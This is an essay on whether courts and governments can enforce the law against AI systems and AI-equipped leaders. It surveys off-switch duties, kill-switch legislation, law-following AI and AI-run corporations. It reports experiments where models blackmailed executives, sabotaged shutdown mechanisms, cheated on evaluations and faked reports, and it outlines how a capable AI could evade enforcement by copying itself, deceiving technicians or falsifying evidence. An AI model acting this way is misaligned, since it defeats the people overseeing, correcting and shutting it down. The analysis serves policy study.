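AI systems might also keep people working by manipulating or coercing them. Planned Obsolescence considers it plausible that AI could control the world while still depending on humans for important physical tasks. Like the soldiers who are all afraid of one another, those people couldn't use the AI's dependence on them against it.

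Cutting off a supply also has to take effect in time, and President Yoon's martial law lasted only six hours. If a leader's robots need replacement chips from Taiwan every few years, Taiwan can't stop a coup already under way by withholding them. By the time the chips wear out, the leader may have found another supplier or have something to offer the old one. The local electricity company could cut the leader's power fast enough, but the leader might soon send armed robots to force it to restore the supply.

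### Enforcers with AI of their own

Enforcers, like their targets, will be able to use AI. Forethought points out that cheap AI labour would let governments use legal powers that they now lack the staff for. This could help against companies and runaway agents, where much of the difficulty is finding out who or what is responsible. Investigators could trace an agent's money through dozens of shell companies, or search hosting companies for its copies, without hiring hundreds of people.

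Giving other people powerful AI would help much less against a head of government. On AXRP, interviewer Daniel Filan asked why other people wouldn't use powerful AI to stop a leader from misusing it. Davidson answered that the leader may control things that opponents can't copy. Even with equally good AI, opponents can't install it on the government's military robots. They also can't give it an agency's legal authority, so it could offer analysis and advice but couldn't issue a permit or send out the police. A court has the same problem, because the executive branch would own the machines that carried out the court's orders.

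An enforcer that needs fewer people is also more dangerous. An understaffed tax office has to choose which cases to pursue, and its inspectors can refuse if the president tells them to investigate someone just because he dislikes her. With AI inspectors, a president could have every opponent's accounts examined for minor errors and leave his friends' accounts alone.

An attacker can also take control of an automated force all at once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a cyberattack can give the attacker control of a country's military power, not just disable it. Someone who broke into a police force's computers today could cause chaos, but couldn't make its officers arrest the judges. Forethought adds that if a country's military systems shared the same software, a few weaknesses might be enough to take over most of them. Automating enforcement would therefore make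 it depend more on the security of its software.

AI police who answered to the courts would solve the problem of the marshals who work for the president, but they could also let judges stage a coup. The courts are safe partly because other people can refuse to obey them too. If a supreme court suddenly claimed the powers of the president and the legislature, the army would probably ignore it, as Forethought points out. AI systems that always deferred to the judges would remove that protection.

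### When a person has AI staff

Suppose Harlow's owner had replaced all sixty employees with AI systems and warehouse robots. The judge could no longer stop the heaters by frightening the packers. But the owner would still need a bank, customers, deliveries of parts and probably an AI company, and the police could still arrest him.

A receiver might even find the job easier with AI staff than with human staff, who include a loyal brother and four packers who may ignore him. He could control the whole AI workforce by taking over the account that gives it instructions. If the owner refused to hand over the password, the receiver could ask the AI company to reset it, or have the warehouse's electricity cut off. Step 3 fails for an employer like this, as long as the state remains much stronger than he is.

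The argument is much stronger for a head of government who commands automated forces. Human police and soldiers may side with a court against him, so he has to worry about prison. If loyal robots replaced them, nobody would be left who could physically stop him. Banks and other companies in the country could still refuse to serve him, but he could send the robots to their offices to force them. That single change would leave courts unable to enforce an order against him unless he chose to obey it.

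If a small loyal force can succeed while the rest of the army does nothing, he wouldn't need to automate the whole army. But he would still need robots that can do a soldier's job, and a government would have to buy them in large numbers. Until then, the officers, legislators and suppliers who have to approve the purchase can still refuse. Afterwards their refusal would achieve much less, so a court that waited for him to break the law might act too late.

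### When an AI system acts for itself

An AI system has none of a president's legal authority. If it is large and runs in a known data centre, it is easier for an enforcer to stop than Harlow, because technicians can disconnect it without persuading it. It may need almost no employees, but that protects it very little while it depends on a building the police can enter.

A small model with copies on thousands of private computers is much closer to the last row of the table. No order would reach all the hosts, and the police couldn't find and seize every machine. Enforcement would probably work about as well as it does against pirated music. Officials could keep the copies away from large hosting companies and banks, which would limit how much the copies could earn and how fast they could spread, but some would survive. How much this matters depends on what a model of that size can do.

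To escape enforcement altogether, an AI system would have to keep its chips powered and repaired without help from people a court can reach, and stop anyone who came to switch it off. It could meet the first condition with robots that can run mines and chip factories, though Cotra and Lee disagree about whether such robots are years or generations away. It wouldn't need the robots if it could frighten or deceive enough technicians into working for it.

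## Proposals for keeping AI systems within reach of the law

Harlow's packers unintentionally helped the court in three ways. The judge could order them to stop, they could refuse the owner's order to carry on, and they had wages and freedom to lose. An AI workforce might not help in any of these ways. Legal scholars have proposed a substitute for each: companies would have a duty to keep a way of stopping an AI system, AI systems would be designed to refuse unlawful orders, and companies run by AI would have property that a court could take.

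### Someone who can stop the system

An AI agent has no single off-switch. It consists of a model, which only produces output, and a program that turns the output into actions. When the model writes a request to send an email, nothing happens until the program that holds the email account sends it. Perez points out that this program is ordinary software, so a company can stop it by cancelling a password or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes. But the model and the program often run on different companies' machines, and stopping one can leave the other running. Perez lists six places where someone could intervene:

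| Where someone intervenes | Who usually controls it | What can continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's output | The model's provider | The program may carry out instructions it already has |
| The agent's connections to tools | The business using the agent | The program may retry or find another tool |
| The server running the program | That business or its cloud provider | Someone may restart the program elsewhere |
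| The servers running the model | The model's provider | The program keeps running, with requests already sent |
| The chips | The chip maker or a regulator | Export controls limit buying chips, not using them |
| The electricity | The utility or data centre | Effects on other systems remain, and logs may be lost |

Perez would require whoever controls each of these places to keep a working way to stop the agent, and to use it when ordered. The companies involved would need a joint plan before anyone deployed the agent. At present they would have to rely on goodwill, as did the antivirus firms, internet registries and service providers that worked together against the Conficker computer worm from 2008. One participant said later that the group couldn't force its members to do anything because they would have quit.

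He also proposes an emergency power. To prevent serious and imminent harm, an agency could order cloud companies, model hosts and the services that carry an agent's requests to interrupt a particular activity. The order would have to give reasons and limit disruption to other customers. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary, and the companies could get a quick review. The order would also have to set conditions for restarting, whereas no law specified what Anthropic had to do to get Fable back online in June.

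An attacker can use a stop command to do harm. In one case Perez describes, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's. Perez therefore wants systems outside the agent to check who is giving a command and whether that person has the authority to give it. The agent shouldn't be able to decide whether the command is valid, or to disable the mechanism that carries it out.

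Some engineers would go further and build chips that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renews their licence. The manufacturer or regulator could then stop a runaway agent's chips without having to find them. But someone would have to decide which licences to renew, and on what evidence. Chips already in use would also lack the mechanism.

Evidence is a problem for any stop order, because the developer usually knows most about what its system can do. Judges face the same difficulty when an agency says it can't work any faster, since the agency knows most about its own work. Perez wants outside evaluators to have a legal right to inspect models and challenge the developer's findings. Some companies have begun to allow this voluntarily. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'.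 Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

Some attempts to stop an agent will fail or come too late, so Perez also proposes limiting the damage in advance. A bank could hold an agent's transfers before they became final, and deleted files could stay recoverable. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to be able to provide a minimum service without AI. A judge could then more easily order the shutdown of an agent that schedules a hospital's surgeries, because the hospital could still treat its most urgent patients.

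These measures work only if the enforcer can identify the activity and the companies behind it, and can reach those companies. They would therefore do little about small models on private computers.

### What the law requires so far

Perez counted a law as having a stop requirement if it let a public authority order a halt, made a company carry one out, or required developers to build in the ability to halt the system. The seven binding instruments among his forty are the European Union's AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, a Vietnamese law and a Californian one.

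Laws on shutting down or withdrawing AI systems vary a great deal. Under Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, developers and providers must respond to a serious incident by fixing, suspending or recalling the system, and the authorities can also require a suspension or recall. Korea lets the head of any central government agency ask for an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, but has no dedicated organisation for carrying one out. California's requirement concerns labelling rather than dangerous agents. A provider must cancel a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated.

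The figure of seven in forty could easily have been different if Perez had made a different selection. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, and others are voluntary standards or companies' own policies, which bind nobody. His more important finding is that none of the forty covers the servers, chips or power supply an agent runs on.

California requires large developers to report cases, outside of testing, in which a model deceives them to escape their controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York will require the same from January 2027. Neither state gives the office that receives the reports any authority to stop the model.

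The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would fill part of this gap. It would require large developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut a system down. After a defined type of incident, the homeland security secretary could order them to take these steps. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force while the secretary decided.

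Perez considers this the closest American proposal to his own, but sees several gaps. The orders would go to the company operating the AI, not to the cloud companies it relies on. The secretary could issue them only after an incident, and they would have no time limit. Congress hadn't passed the bill when Perez wrote in early October. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers and some operators of computing clusters to have shutdown capabilities, but the governor vetoed it.

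The main federal development since the summer is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September. It recommends internal controls and outside audits but doesn't mention halting a system. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December. The auditors might find evidence that a system should be stopped, but the accord gives nobody the power to order it.

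### AI that refuses unlawful orders

An off-switch gives the court someone to command, but it doesn't replace subordinates who refuse or delay, as some of President Yoon's officers did on the night of martial law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building refusal into AI systems themselves. It mainly concerns future agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer.

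Such an agent could be loyal to its user in two ways. A *law-following AI* works for the user but refuses to break the law for him. An *AI henchman* breaks the law whenever that serves the user's interests. Like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit, it still obeys laws when getting caught would hurt the user more than the crime would help him.

An AI henchman could be a better accomplice than a human. It wouldn't betray its user for a lighter sentence, and the user might be able to erase its memory. It could also hide the crime from the user, who could then plausibly deny knowing about it. O'Keefe and colleagues expect demand for AI henchmen if the law doesn't prevent it, because every legal limit on an agent makes it less useful to someone who wants to ignore that limit.

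They worry most about governments using AI henchmen, which would not fear being prosecuted themselves, as human officials do. In one of their scenarios, set in 2032, a president who is losing her re-election campaign secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her opponent. AI henchmen would consider only whether the order was likely to get the president into trouble.

To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents. This wouldn't require making them legal persons, who have rights as well as duties. The law already protects young children while expecting little of them, and it could impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights. Some critics object that AI is a tool, and that we don't blame a knife for a stabbing. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that if a knife could sense that someone was about to use it for murder, and could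 retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

In practice, people would still have to make the agents comply. Legislators could place that responsibility on those who develop, possess, deploy or use an agent, and could enforce it in several ways:

- **Liability after harm.** Courts could make people pay for the damage their henchmen cause, or let victims sue the government over its henchmen.
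- **Tests before deployment.** An agency that wanted AI agents for sensitive work would have to show that they achieved a minimum score on a test of following the law.
- **Cancelling the results.** Courts could let someone out of a contract that a henchman had tricked them into signing, or set aside a henchman's official decisions.
- **Checks while agents run.** Government agents could refuse to deal with agents that lacked a certificate, and chips could refuse to run them.

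O'Keefe and colleagues favour testing AI agents before they are used for high-risk government work, because lawbreaking by a deceptive agent may be hard to detect and officials are often immune from lawsuits. They are less sure what to require of private companies.

A minimum score on refusal tests might offer less protection than it seems to. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, correctly refused between 85% and 99% of requests that broke the rules it was tested on. Suppose an agent refuses 99% of unlawful orders, and a leader rephrases the same order a hundred times. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A leader who asked a hundred human officers would probably provoke a leak, but he might be able to erase an AI agent's memory after each refusal.

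It is also unclear whose interpretation of the law the agent should follow. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having it predict what a court would decide, without counting on a bribed judge or a pardon. But courts are unlikely ever to rule on many of the rules that bind the executive branch. The American president also has authority to interpret the law for that branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether an agent could reject his interpretation. If it couldn't, a president might get it to carry out an unlawful order by declaring the order lawful. If every agent instead followed the courts, a single trial judge might change how all of them behaved.

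A more basic objection is that the proposal seems to assume training works. Developers who could reliably train an AI to obey the law could probably also train it to accept correction, and then there would be much less need to force it. If an AI resists correction, some of its training has already failed, and its training to follow the law may have failed too.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that current methods give no strong guarantee that an advanced agent will follow the law, even when its developers want it to. They propose requiring developers and users to demonstrate that it will, at least for the most dangerous jobs, and encouraging research on better methods. They also note that other safeguards around an unreliable model can make the whole system safer. Their proposal also addresses a danger that exists even if training succeeds, because an AI that does exactly what its user wants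 would break the law if its user wanted it to.

This proposal deals well with henchmen but less well with an AI that conceals its aims. Perez reviews evidence that models can manipulate the tests. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to hide an ability unless it received a password. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that every leading model it tested had tried to cheat on evaluations, and that none reliably admitted it. An agent could pass the examination for a government job by obeying the law only when it suspected it was being tested.

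### Giving an AI system something to lose

A court could also try to influence an AI system through its interests, as it influenced Harlow's packers by threatening them with contempt. But the court would first have to know which system to punish. *How to Count AIs* illustrates this difficulty with a story set in 2030. A householder lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection, and the agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and no one can establish which one approved connecting to that network.

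The article proposes a new kind of company, an *algorithmic corporation* or *A-corp*, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It would own property and could make contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would need a secure digital certificate to have legal effect. The human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could then grant narrower permissions to other AI systems. Unlike LoPucki's algorithmic entities, which may have no human behind them, an A-corp would always have an identifiable owner.

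The argument that this would make AI systems behave lawfully has four steps:

1. Whatever an AI system wants to achieve, it needs money, electricity and computing power.
2. It holds these resources through an A-corp.
3. A manager that gives control to systems with different goals may lose the resources. Managers therefore have a reason to choose carefully, and A-corps whose managers choose badly tend to run out of money.
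4. The surviving A-corps each pursue a fairly consistent set of goals, so a court can influence them by threatening to take their property.

The last step also answers Kolt's doubt that ordinary incentives would work on agents that don't by default value money or freedom, because even an agent that wants only to prove theorems has a reason to avoid losing its computers.

A penalty still has to outweigh what the agent gains by breaking the law, and a court can't take more than it can find.

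Suppose an A-corp has $50,000 and could make another $20,000 illegally. If it is caught, a court takes everything. With a 25% chance of getting caught, the A-corp would have an average of 0.75 × $70,000, or $52,500, after breaking the law, compared with $50,000 if it obeyed. The chance of getting caught would have to exceed about 29% before obeying left it with more money on average. This assumes that twice as much money is twice as useful to the A-corp, and ignores anything it could have earned later. O'Keefe and colleagues mention the same weakness in penalties against ordinary companies, which may not have enough money to pay for the harm they do.

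How well the threat works also depends on the agent's goal. An agent that only needs to finish a task tonight has little reason to care if a court takes its money next year. Perez cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that if an agent weighs everything on one ordinary scale, no finite penalty can make disobeying a shutdown command always the worse choice. A large enough reward for the task would outweigh any such penalty.

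The threat of losing an A-corp's property can deter an AI system only if the system can't easily get what it needs elsewhere. *How to Count AIs* argues that governments would have to require A-corps because voluntary adoption wouldn't be enough. Even then, court penalties would do much less to deter a system that could steal computing power or earn cryptocurrency through an unregistered copy.

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 show that threats can strongly affect what AI models do, though often not in the way a court would want. Perez describes three:

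- **Threatening to replace the model.** In a 2025 study by Anthropic, models worked in a simulated company that was about to decommission them. Five leading models blackmailed the responsible executive in 79% to 96% of runs.
- **Shutting down during a task.** Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Some sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish their work, in up to 97% of runs for the worst cases, even when explicitly told to allow it. Most models were more likely to resist when that instruction was in the standing orders that outrank a user's messages.
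- **Threatening dismissal.** In a case study by Lu and colleagues in 2026, AI agents managing money faked profit reports when they faced dismissal. They then overwrote the original data and denied having done so.

These results support the claim that an AI doesn't need feelings to respond to a threat. They also suggest that a threat can lead to blackmail or deception when either seems likely to avert it. But the researchers designed the situations to put models under pressure, and models often suspect they are being tested. In a set of more realistic, harmless scenarios from 2026, the rate of misbehaviour aimed at resisting shutdown was only about 16%.

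None of these experiments measured deterrence directly. The models in the simulated company were going to be replaced whether they committed blackmail or not, and the money managers faced dismissal for poor results. A fine is different because its target can avoid the loss by obeying, and the experiments leave open whether that would make these models more honest.

### When the AI is capable and unwilling

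Suppose an AI system that runs a company aims to continue an activity that a court has forbidden, and it can deceive most of the people who check on it.

Training the AI system to follow the law has failed in this case, whatever its test results showed. Inspectors might still discover the failure in time to keep the system out of a sensitive job, but it would probably be harder to detect in a more capable system.

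The A-corp could still work, because an unwilling system may obey to protect its property. But a more capable system has more alternatives. It might move money before a hearing, keep a copy of itself outside the A-corp or persuade the owner to lie for it. It would obey only while it expected those alternatives to turn out worse than obeying.

As long as an AI needs machines that other people control, Perez's proposed duty to maintain off-switches is the strongest of the three proposals against an unwilling system, because a technician can disconnect a server without the AI's consent. To avoid this, the AI would have to stop the technician from acting, perhaps by hiding, copying itself elsewhere or falsifying the evidence that would justify a shutdown.

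Perez also discusses a proposal by Vincent Conitzer that tries to make an AI's capability help the enforcer. Developers would build an AI whose main goal was to be switched off. A weak system couldn't achieve this and would do useful work as its second choice, while one strong enough to escape its controls would shut itself down. Developers would still have to succeed in giving the AI that goal, so the doubt about training applies here too. They would also have to stop building stronger systems once one had shut itself down.

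The proposals would work better together. Taking an A-corp's computing power requires someone who can switch it off, and Perez wants companies to maintain that ability. Law-following agents could also do the job of the bank clerk who freezes an account. If most banks and cloud companies used agents that refused to deal with an outlaw system, the system could lose access to their services even with few humans involved.

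The proposals rank differently in usefulness against a president with a loyal AI workforce. An agency under his control might hold the emergency power to stop AI systems, and a court's fine on an A-corp would not affect his robots. Law-following agents would be the main obstacle, because they could refuse his illegal orders, as some human officers would. But his government would choose and test those agents, so legislators would have to set the requirements and assign the testing to someone else before the government bought them.
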